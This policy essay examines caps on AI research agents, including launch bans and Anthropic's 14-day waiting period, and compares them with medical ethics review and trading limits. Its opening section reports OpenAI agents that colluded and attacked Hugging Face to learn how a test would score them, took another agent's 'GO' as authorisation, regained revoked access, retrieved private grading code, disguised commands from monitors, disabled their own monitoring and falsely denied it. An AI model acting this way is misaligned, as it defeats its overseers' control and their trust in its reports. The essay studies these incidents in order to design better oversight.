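A launch ban is only as good as the permissions behind it, and OpenAI's agents got past several kinds of restriction in 2026.

The July break-in started with a test of the models' hacking skills, for which OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test would score them so that they could fool it. METR's team relied heavily on AI to read the enormous transcripts, so the details are less certain than if people had read them in full.

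Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment and refused to take part, while others recognised this and carried on. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A written instruction to wait for approval does very little to restrain agents if they will accept approval from each other.

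Written instructions can still help. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. That would reduce 700 attackers to about seven. But in July one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others, so seven might be enough to cause a serious incident.

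The technical barriers failed as well. By 8 July, before the attack, OpenAI had revoked credentials that the agents shouldn't have had, tightened access and rebuilt the affected software. Agents regained internet access the same day by another route. They used some flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about, and the company was not monitoring their written reasoning during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

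The events of 19 July are more relevant to bans on starting training runs, because the target was OpenAI itself. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of five agents that built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The cluster supported the isolated virtual computers in which agents work, and OpenAI mentions no training runs started with this access. But an administrator can often override the rules that apply to ordinary accounts, so withholding launch credentials might not stop agents that gained the same access to a training cluster.

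Control over launches should therefore be separate from the systems that agents use every day, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the other. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI draws a similar lesson about making security controls independent of one another. An AI company should also keep its record of who started each run where agents can't edit it. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

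On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). Neither incident required a sophisticated break-in. One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI thought this might be a harmless kind of over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

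A launch ban that exists only as written policy could fail in the same way. An engineer who tells an agent to "get the next run going by Monday" may only want it to prepare the run, but the agent may take the message as approval to start. If the agent has no launch credentials, its attempt to start the run will fail with an error message. Asking the agent afterwards what it did would not be a reliable substitute for withholding the credentials.

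Withholding credentials stops only agents that can't get around the restriction. Before relying on a launch ban, a company could test it by telling its agents to try to start a harmless run on an isolated copy of the training system. The company would need to use its most capable internal model and repeat the test whenever it had a stronger one.

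## Anthropic's waiting period before a new model may do research

The waiting period is the only one of the four autonomy caps that a leading AI company has announced for itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it on 30 November 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it.

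Amodei wants the law to go further and make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. This "speed limit" is one of five principles he proposes for legislation. The others are risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a block on models whose capabilities have advanced beyond the company's safety and security measures.

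The speed limit is an attempt to separate acceptable forms of recursive self-improvement from dangerous ones. Anthropic's models have for years helped write code that filters training data, which Amodei considers unremarkable. But he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Models can't do this yet, but they may be able to soon.

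The Straits Times attributes Anthropic's choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors and competitors. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had already argued that if a company has the best model and says AI should slow down, it should keep its own staff from using that model for frontier research. Howard himself opposes a slowdown, and his thread, quoted in Willison (2026), was mainly about the danger of one company getting far ahead of everyone else. A 14-day wait does little to reduce that danger, because Anthropic can start using the model for research on day 15 even if nobody outside the company has access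 to it.

### What a wait costs in research speed

During a waiting period, agents continue doing research with the previous model. How much the wait slows research depends on how much more useful the new model would have been.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that models improve steadily, and that every 120 days of improvement doubles the speed of research. If a company may use only models that are at least d days old, it works at this fraction of its full speed:

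2^(−d/120)

A 14-day wait then reduces research speed by about 8%, a 60-day wait by 29% and a 90-day wait by 41%. The table also covers a nine-month wait and two cases in which models improve faster.

| Wait | Speed doubles every 120 days | Every 60 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | −8% | −15% | −28% |
| 60 days | −29% | −50% | −75% |
| 90 days | −41% | −65% | −88% |
| 270 days | −79% | −96% | −99.8% |

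A waiting period of fixed length slows research more when progress is faster, because a two-week-old model is then further behind the newest one. It therefore interferes little with research at today's pace and much more during the kind of acceleration that people worry about. A fixed ceiling on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, by contrast, slows progress by roughly the same percentage whether models are improving slowly or quickly.

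Research speed is probably doubling less often than every 120 days at present. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's progress in late 2026 was twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025. If research speed doubles once a year, a 14-day wait reduces it by less than 3%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days reduces it by 11% to 16%.

To estimate the delay in days, suppose instead that improvement comes in steps. Each new model takes 120 days of work at today's speed, and each one doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, the next five models take 120, 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 days, so the fifth arrives after about 233 days. With a 14-day wait, the company works at half its possible speed for two weeks after each model, so it loses a week each time. The four waits before the fifth model delay it by 28 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by about 98 days and a 90-day wait by about 128.

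If the gaps between models kept halving, the company would build infinitely many models by day 240. No real company could do that, but it is an extreme version of what Amodei hopes to prevent with the wait, which he compares to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. With a waiting period, every model has to exist for 14 or 60 days before it can speed anything up, so progress can't become infinitely fast. It can still become very fast, and the sixth model in the example takes only 15 days even with a 60-day wait.

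The waiting period is therefore a "speed limit" only in a loose sense. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how to regulate a technology when companies learn about it privately, both by scaling it up and by waiting. It shows that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive cap on how much the technology can grow per unit of time. A waiting period sets no such cap, though an agency that could lengthen the wait might achieve something similar if it acted quickly enough.

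### Forecasts of the delay

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect with its much more detailed model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the takeoff, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

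The forecast for a wait of 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A rule that covered only major new models would achieve less. The results are medians of very wide distributions, so the actual delays could be much shorter or longer. Lifland considers the longer wait a good first step but would like it to be even longer.

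Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. A 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They say the effect is small because, as in the toy calculation, research continues with a model that is only slightly behind. Amodei had written in an earlier essay, published in September, that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals wouldn't provide that much time.

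A four-month delay is large if little time is left. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecast for the automation of nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. If a rule started in January 2027, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would extend the remaining time by more than half.

But that date is very uncertain. ronbodkin built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model that separates two kinds of research judgement. The first is predicting which results from small experiments will hold up in large ones, and AI can get better at this by checking its predictions. The second is knowing whether a gain on a test is a gain in what people want, which is much harder to check. In this variant, the white-collar milestone arrives in June 2027 if AI improves at both as fast as the project assumes, and in February 2029 if it improves at the second only a sixth as fast.

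One assumption therefore changes the date by 20 months, about four to six times as much as the legal waiting period would. Slower progress would also make the wait less effective, because last month's model would be less far behind and the company would lose less by using it, although the rule would have longer to take effect.

Häggström did a much simpler calculation. If the industry is six generations of models away from losing control, and each generation has to wait 14 days, the waits delay that loss by 84 days. Häggström assumed that no progress takes place during the waits, and said that six generations might be a large overestimate. Since research continues during the wait, each one should delay the next model by less than 14 days.

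### The six-week pretraining delay

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision. Anthropic will postpone the run again if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

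Lifland forecasts that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay. The company's other research continues in the meantime. When the run starts, it can presumably use any better methods researchers found during those six weeks, so the company recovers much of the lost time.

Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers and perhaps its lead, even if the delay barely changes when AI as a whole reaches a given level of capability.

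Anthropic's voluntary reassignment of staff may matter more than the delay itself. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from the main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more were moving, including several of the most senior. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped free people for this work, and that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland's estimate of a two- or three-day slowdown covers only the postponed run. The total slowdown could be greater if over 100 people stop doing capabilities research for a long time.

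Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the wider strategy behind these steps, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, people who choose to work there can tell its rivals that the practice was the reason, which makes the rivals interested in adopting it too. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is still woefully inadequate, so its good influence on rivals' practices doesn't justify encouraging them to race. He also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small.

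Amodei answers some of this in his essay. He concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field and that Anthropic could exert some influence from second place, but maintains that a leader has more influence over the others. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes has and sometimes hasn't. The 14-day wait is an easy way to test whether other companies follow the leader, because outsiders will be able to see whether OpenAI and Google adopt waiting periods of their own.

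### Longer waits and other designs

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer wait, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In December 2026, that would limit them to models from early March or before. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research work around then, so a nine-month wait could undo much of the recent growth in what agents do, while a 14-day wait would barely affect it.

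The other reason for such a long wait is the risk of sabotage. The first models able to corrupt research or pass their own goals on to their successors would have to stay out of AI research for nine months after training, which would give people more time to discover what those models were like.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) compares this kind of rule with a cap on compute for capabilities research, such as the 15% cap Dean proposed earlier in November. It defines a lag of X months to mean that a company may use only models that are X months old, or models no more capable than those it had X months ago. A freeze instead sets a capability level above which no model may do AI research, however old it is.

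They conclude that compute ceilings are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, but say they might well change their minds. If one is much easier to pass into law, they think people should push for it. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two approaches, because the ceiling slows research immediately and the lag has more long-term benefits. In August the AI Futures Project had recommended choosing only one.

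Tadepalli argues that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. This is a reason not to rely on a waiting period alone, because a company that has to use a two-month-old model can still buy more chips and run more experiments.

Lifland and Dean published their comparison in response to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who would rather block the internal deployment of models than move compute away from capabilities research. Hubinger mostly has in mind a system based on risk assessments, in which a model would stay out of use until the company could show that the risk was acceptable. A waiting period, by contrast, ends on a set date whatever the company has found. Requiring a risk assessment would be better if people could judge risk reliably, because it would keep a dangerous model blocked on day 15 and let a safe one be used without needless delay. Lifland doubts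 that people can do this. He supports giving the government the power to block internal deployment, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still so weak.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes keeping the fixed period but starting it when the model is released to the public. The model could not help build its successor until it had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Users would find problems that the company had missed, and governments would see what the most capable models could do. Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help the company build the next one.

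A company might object that its best model is too dangerous to release. Patel answers that such a model certainly can't be trusted to build the next generation of AI. The released version could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for their own models during the 90 days. But the rule would pressure a company to release models before its safeguards were ready. Parekh notes that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its checks for misuse. Under Patel's rule, the 90 days for those models wouldn't have started.

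In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes a similar rule without the 90-day wait, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about five points ahead of its best public one on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.6 were three points apart.

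### Ways around the wait

Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose a regulator took this to mean a gain of at least five points on the index, and a company improved its research model by four points every month. If the regulator compared each version only with the one before, the company would never have to wait, even though its model would gain 48 points in a year.

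The solution is to compare each version with the last model that completed a waiting period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind, which would cover a whole family of models as soon as any version became substantially more capable than the last one to finish its wait. In the example, the second upgrade would trigger the rule because it brings the total gain to eight points. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, and models below a minimum level of capability wouldn't have to wait.

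A company could also exploit the starting date. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, but a frontier model is trained in several stages, and the company can always train it a bit more. If the clock started after the first stage, staff could finish the model during the wait and start using it as soon as the time was up. annawang proposes starting a separate clock for each saved version when the company sends an auditor that version's hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights that changes with any further training. The company could keep training during the wait, because a ban would give it a reason to save fewer versions for testing and would cause unused research ideas to pile up.

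A 14-day wait may change little, even at an honest company, because developers normally test a model before they let all their staff use it. If Anthropic already spent ten days on this testing, the new commitment would add only four.

Using the new model to train other models would be harder to detect. During the wait, the company could have it solve thousands of programming problems and then train the previous model on the solutions. The previous model would become more capable, and it could do research straight away because it had already completed its wait. A good rule would count producing training data as research, though a company might argue that it isn't. Dean and Larsen's compute proposal similarly counts generating or filtering data as capabilities work. The rule would also treat the retrained model as a new one and compare its capabilities with those of the last model to complete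 the wait.

Because safety and security work is exempt, teams could relabel capabilities research to avoid the waiting period. A team might use the new model to build a difficult set of tests for dangerous behaviour, and later use the same tests as training tasks. Or it might ask the model for faster software to run safety experiments, which would speed up every other experiment too. Dean and Larsen would classify work as capabilities research if it had any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improved safety. That rule would prevent most of this relabelling, but it would also keep the new model from doing some useful safety research.

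Small violations matter more for a waiting period than for a ceiling on compute. A company that exceeds a compute ceiling by 2% gains very little. But during a waiting period, a researcher could let the old model run a thousand experiments and then ask the new one which result to pursue. This would take very little compute and might provide much of the new model's benefit.

An auditor would therefore need records of individual uses, not just totals. Dean and Larsen's logging scheme would also record which model handled each internal request, who sent it and whether the output went into training. They suggest that auditors could use these records to enforce waiting periods. The records wouldn't show what a researcher learned by reading an answer to a question labelled as safety work, so other research would still get some benefit from the model during the waiting period.

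The exemption also weakens the wait as a safety measure. On its first day, a model whose goals nobody has properly tested may search Anthropic's internal systems for security holes or help write the tests for its successor. annawang would allow only safety testing during the wait. That is safer, but the company would lose its best tool for finding security flaws, and according to Parekh, Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding those 18,000 issues. As a compromise, the new model could look for flaws in an isolated copy of the systems while people and older models make the repairs.

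Two weeks may also be too short for useful testing. annawang would start with about ten days and increase the wait towards 90, since some problems appear only when many agents work together, or when a model has a long task or remembers earlier ones. At OpenAI, about two months passed between an agent's first forbidden note to others in May and the attack on Hugging Face in July. If Anthropic's testers find something worrying on day 13, they will need more than one day to investigate it, and Anthropic currently decides whether to give them more time.

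## What approval rules and hard limits did in medical research and share trading

Autonomy caps are too new to have a track record, but two other fields have years of experience with similar rules. In medical research, a committee judges each study before it starts, as a reviewer would judge each agent's experiment under an approval rule. In share trading, software blocks orders that exceed a set limit, much as a scheduler would enforce a limit on the number of agents.

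### What ethics review costs

A US researcher who wants to study people usually needs approval from an ethics committee, known as an institutional review board. The committee weighs the study's risks against its benefits and checks that participants will understand what they are agreeing to. It can approve the study, ask for changes or refuse.

In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Lee Green, Julie Lowery and colleagues recorded what it took to get review board approval for one study at 43 clinics for US veterans. The study was observational, so it collected information without changing anyone's treatment. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Staff spent about 4,680 hours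 on the approvals, or 109 hours per site. Three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form, and only 12% wanted any substantive change.

*The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a similar study at nine sites, which exchanged over 15,000 pages without substantially changing the study's essential procedures. It concludes that the review had no discernible effect on the protection of participants. No participant was harmed, but a study like this was unlikely to harm anyone, so it can't show how committees handle dangerous research.

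Both studies needed approval from many committees at once, which is probably the worst case. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) looked at the wider evidence and found that review was likely to be burdensome only in this situation. Waits at a single institution can be much shorter. The table summarises the thirteen monthly medians from December 2023 to December 2024 in UT Southwestern's *New Study Median Turnaround Time*.

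| Type of review | Calendar days to approval in a middling month | Fastest and slowest months |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from full rules | 17 | 9 and 25 |
| Expedited | 32 | 24 and 51 |
| Full committee | 48 | 38 and 85 |
| Reliance on an outside committee | 25 | 9 and 45 |

Much of the waiting may be avoidable. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, cites a "Real-Time IRB" project that cut the turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. If a committee can reach its decision in 19 days, most of the other 44 days probably went to queues and correspondence. Pearce is a fierce critic of the current system, and some of the longer delays he cites cover more than ethics review. For example, the median of 784 days to open a site in a stroke trial is counted from the first submission to any regulator.

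These waits would disrupt AI research far more. A 48-day review adds about 4% to a three-year drug trial, but it would make a 20-hour AI experiment take 58 times as long.

### Whether committees protect anyone

Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 empirical studies of US ethics committees. The studies documented slow reviews and inconsistent decisions. None tested whether the committees effectively protected participants.

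Later work has mostly not filled that gap. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covered roughly 200 papers, of which 53% examined how committees were set up and 28% measured how long they took. The papers that assessed how well committees worked most often compared them with existing standards, which shows whether a committee follows the standards but not whether following them helps anyone.

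The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2023 that the two agencies overseeing the committees had not assessed how effective the committees were, as the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* notes. According to the GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), there are about 2,300 committees in the US, and one agency aims to make only three or four routine inspections a year, a rate at which it would need more than 570 years to visit them all.

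Committees may be useful despite the missing evidence. The US made them compulsory in the 1970s, after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A researcher today would expect a committee to refuse such a study and so would never propose it. This deterrent effect could be the main benefit of ethics review, but the committees' records don't show it. It is also very hard to measure, because nobody would let a randomly chosen half of dangerous studies skip review.

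*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study in which Lidz and colleagues observed 104 committee reviews at ten large medical institutions. Committees requested changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews but didn't compare risks and benefits in half of them. When a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews didn't address ways to reduce it. Some members may have thought about these questions before the meeting. Still, correcting a form is much easier than judging whether an experiment is worth the risk, and people reviewing agents' proposals would also be tempted to focus on the easier task.

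Adding another review doesn't necessarily lighten the existing one. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* compared ethics review at seven sites before and after they introduced or revised a separate check of scientific quality. The median time in ethics review rose from 24 to 30 days, and committees sent back a larger share of applications.

### Attempts to cut the paperwork

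Requiring a single approval is the obvious remedy for a study that needs 43. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, has required most of its multi-site studies to use a single review committee since January 2018. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, added a similar requirement in January 2020.

Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, report on a workshop where people from 47 institutions and agencies discussed the results of single IRB review. Most institutions that relied on another institution's committee still did an internal review, understandably, because they remained responsible for the research at their own sites. This internal review could be almost as thorough as the local review that the outside committee's was supposed to replace.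 Research teams also had to pass information between the committee and every site, which few had the training or staff to do.

The workshop collected experiences and didn't measure delays, so it can't show how much time the reform saved or cost. It does undermine the view, which Pearce attributes to another researcher, Min-Fu Tsan, that the problem is solved. At UT Southwestern, relying on an outside committee took about half as long as a full local review, but the two routes may handle different kinds of studies, and the figures may leave out some of the time the outside committee spent.

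An AI company could run into the same problem if it let one reviewer approve an experiment on behalf of several teams, because a team that would still be blamed for a bad result has good reason to check the experiment again.

The other remedy is to exempt low-risk research. In January 2019, the revised Common Rule widened the exemptions. According to *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, regulators had considered excluding some research from the rule altogether, but commenters asked who would decide whether an exclusion applied and how to document it. Exemptions raise the same questions, and at UT Southwestern even an exempt study typically waited 17 days, presumably because somebody had to confirm that it qualified. A compute threshold for agents' experiments would avoid this wait because software could apply it.

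### The Market Access Rule

Share trading is too fast for a person to approve each order. By 2010, some US brokers were letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks, known as "naked" access. That November, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that pass this access on to customers. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, explains that the rule responds to the risks of rapid automated trading and would effectively end naked access.

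The rule requires controls that stop a bad order before it reaches the market. They must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a total credit or capital limit set in advance. If a broker has a limit of $100 million, and its positions and outstanding orders already total $98 million, its software should reject another order for $5 million. The controls must also catch orders that are probably mistakes, because the price or size is far out of line or because they duplicate earlier orders. Brokers must describe their controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

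These checks slightly delayed some orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied the last part of the rule, which took effect in November 2011. They found that these changes gave the firms that offer to buy and sell shares more time to update their prices when news arrived, so faster traders took advantage of outdated prices less often. Because of competition, the whole benefit went to other traders as lower costs. The small delay therefore improved the market, but this result doesn't show how many accidents the rule prevented.

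### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-known failure under the rule happened at Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That code had counted the shares traded and stopped once an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the old code. In late July 2012, a technician installing new software on eight servers missed one. The new software reused a switch that had once activated the old code. On the missed server, certain orders would therefore start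 the old code, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began sending staff emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the old code. The system sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

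Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. The positions were in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in under a second if the trades came at an even pace. But the firm had not linked that limit to any system that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on a person to watch it, gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

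Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the problem while the router kept trading. In the process, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

The Market Access Rule had already applied to Knight for more than a year. The firm's staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Eight senior employees signed statements supporting the chief executive's annual certificate. Because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, the certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices. It fixed that problem but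 didn't check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and a rival, Getco, helped rescue the firm and later merged with it.

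One disaster can't show how well the rule works in general, because the SEC would have had no reason to write 15 pages about a runaway program that another broker's limits stopped after two seconds.

### Human judgement and automatic ceilings

An automatic limit acts in time and isn't weakened by fatigue, but it can only check what software can measure. A trading limit can catch an order that is a thousand times too large, but it can't detect whether the trade is fraudulent. An ethics committee, by contrast, can refuse a study because it would mislead the participants. A ceiling on chip-hours has the same weakness as the trading limit, since a dangerous experiment may need very little compute.

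Knight needed both automated and human checks. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have stopped the excess orders. The SEC also found that having someone double-check the installation could have prevented the whole incident. A second technician would have had to check only eight servers, while software could have monitored the 4 million orders. By the same logic, people at an AI company should approve changes to the agents' permissions, monitoring and underlying models, and let software control the routine volume. They should also decide beforehand who can shut the agents down and when.

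Knight's certificates also show why an auditor should test such limits with a harmless job, the way it would test a launch ban, rather than rely on a written description.

But the comparison is weakest on pacing, because the SEC didn't write its rule to slow trading. A broker can set its limits well above its normal business, so that they affect almost nothing until something goes wrong, while a limit meant to slow AI research has to block work the company wants to do every day. Knight failed to connect a control that would have saved it $460 million, even though it had an obvious interest in doing so. An AI company would have much less reason to maintain a limit that slows its research.

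Ethics committees do cause real delays, but those are also a side effect, and much of the burden falls on applicants. The 109 hours that each veterans' site required would discourage most people from submitting a frivolous proposal. An agent can fill in the same forms in minutes and answer every query immediately, so the paperwork would hardly restrain agents but would burden the reviewers.

Neither field had workers that improve their successors. Knight's router did not become more capable as it ran, and it wasn't looking for a way around the limits. A delayed medical study usually delays only its own results and whatever depends on them, but a limit on research agents holds back more progress over time because the agents help improve later models. Knight's staff could see the unwanted shares within minutes, whereas a flaw that an agent passes on to the next model might stay hidden much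 longer.

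## Definitions, triggers and enforcement in company policy and law

Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because nothing connected it to the trading system. A limit on research agents could fail in more ways. It needs someone to define when it applies and which work it covers, someone to check compliance, and consequences for the company if it breaks the limit. Anthropic's 14-day wait leaves most of this to Anthropic, which decides which models advance the frontier and which uses count as safety work. Because the wait is voluntary, the company would face little beyond embarrassment for breaking it.

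### Anthropic's threshold

A waiting period starts with each new model. Another kind of rule would start only when AI research began to speed up dangerously, and a trigger of this kind already exists in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

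- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did over at least three generations of models without that help.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

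Doubling the rate of progress requires more than doubling the yearly gain, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and methods that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at twice that rate has to match two normal years, so it needs an 81-fold gain.

By mid-July Anthropic was very close to the threshold. METR's figure of 1.97 came from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, in which, according to Brinsa, the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

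Anthropic's position then changed within days. On 2 November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra argued that it already had. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in another amendment to its prospectus, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. These statements can both be true because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

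It makes sense to let expected acceleration count toward a trigger. By the time benchmarks show an acceleration, the research behind it is months old, and Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

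Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to switch off any agents. The company plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, better internal attacks on its safeguards, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic calls those public goals and "not hard commitments". It also recommends that developers at this level make a strong argument that their models have no dangerous goals, but says it can't promise to do so on its own.

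Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have such a model have contained the catastrophic risks, and its own protections are worse than theirs. In a close race between companies with weak safeguards, which is the case that worries people most, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

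So little depends on the threshold that nobody has had much reason to argue over the difference between 1.97 and 2. If crossing it forced a company to switch off most of its agents, that difference could be worth billions of dollars. The company would have a strong incentive to prefer whichever analysis gave 1.9, and METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. If the limit tightened gradually, the company would have less to gain from any one estimate.

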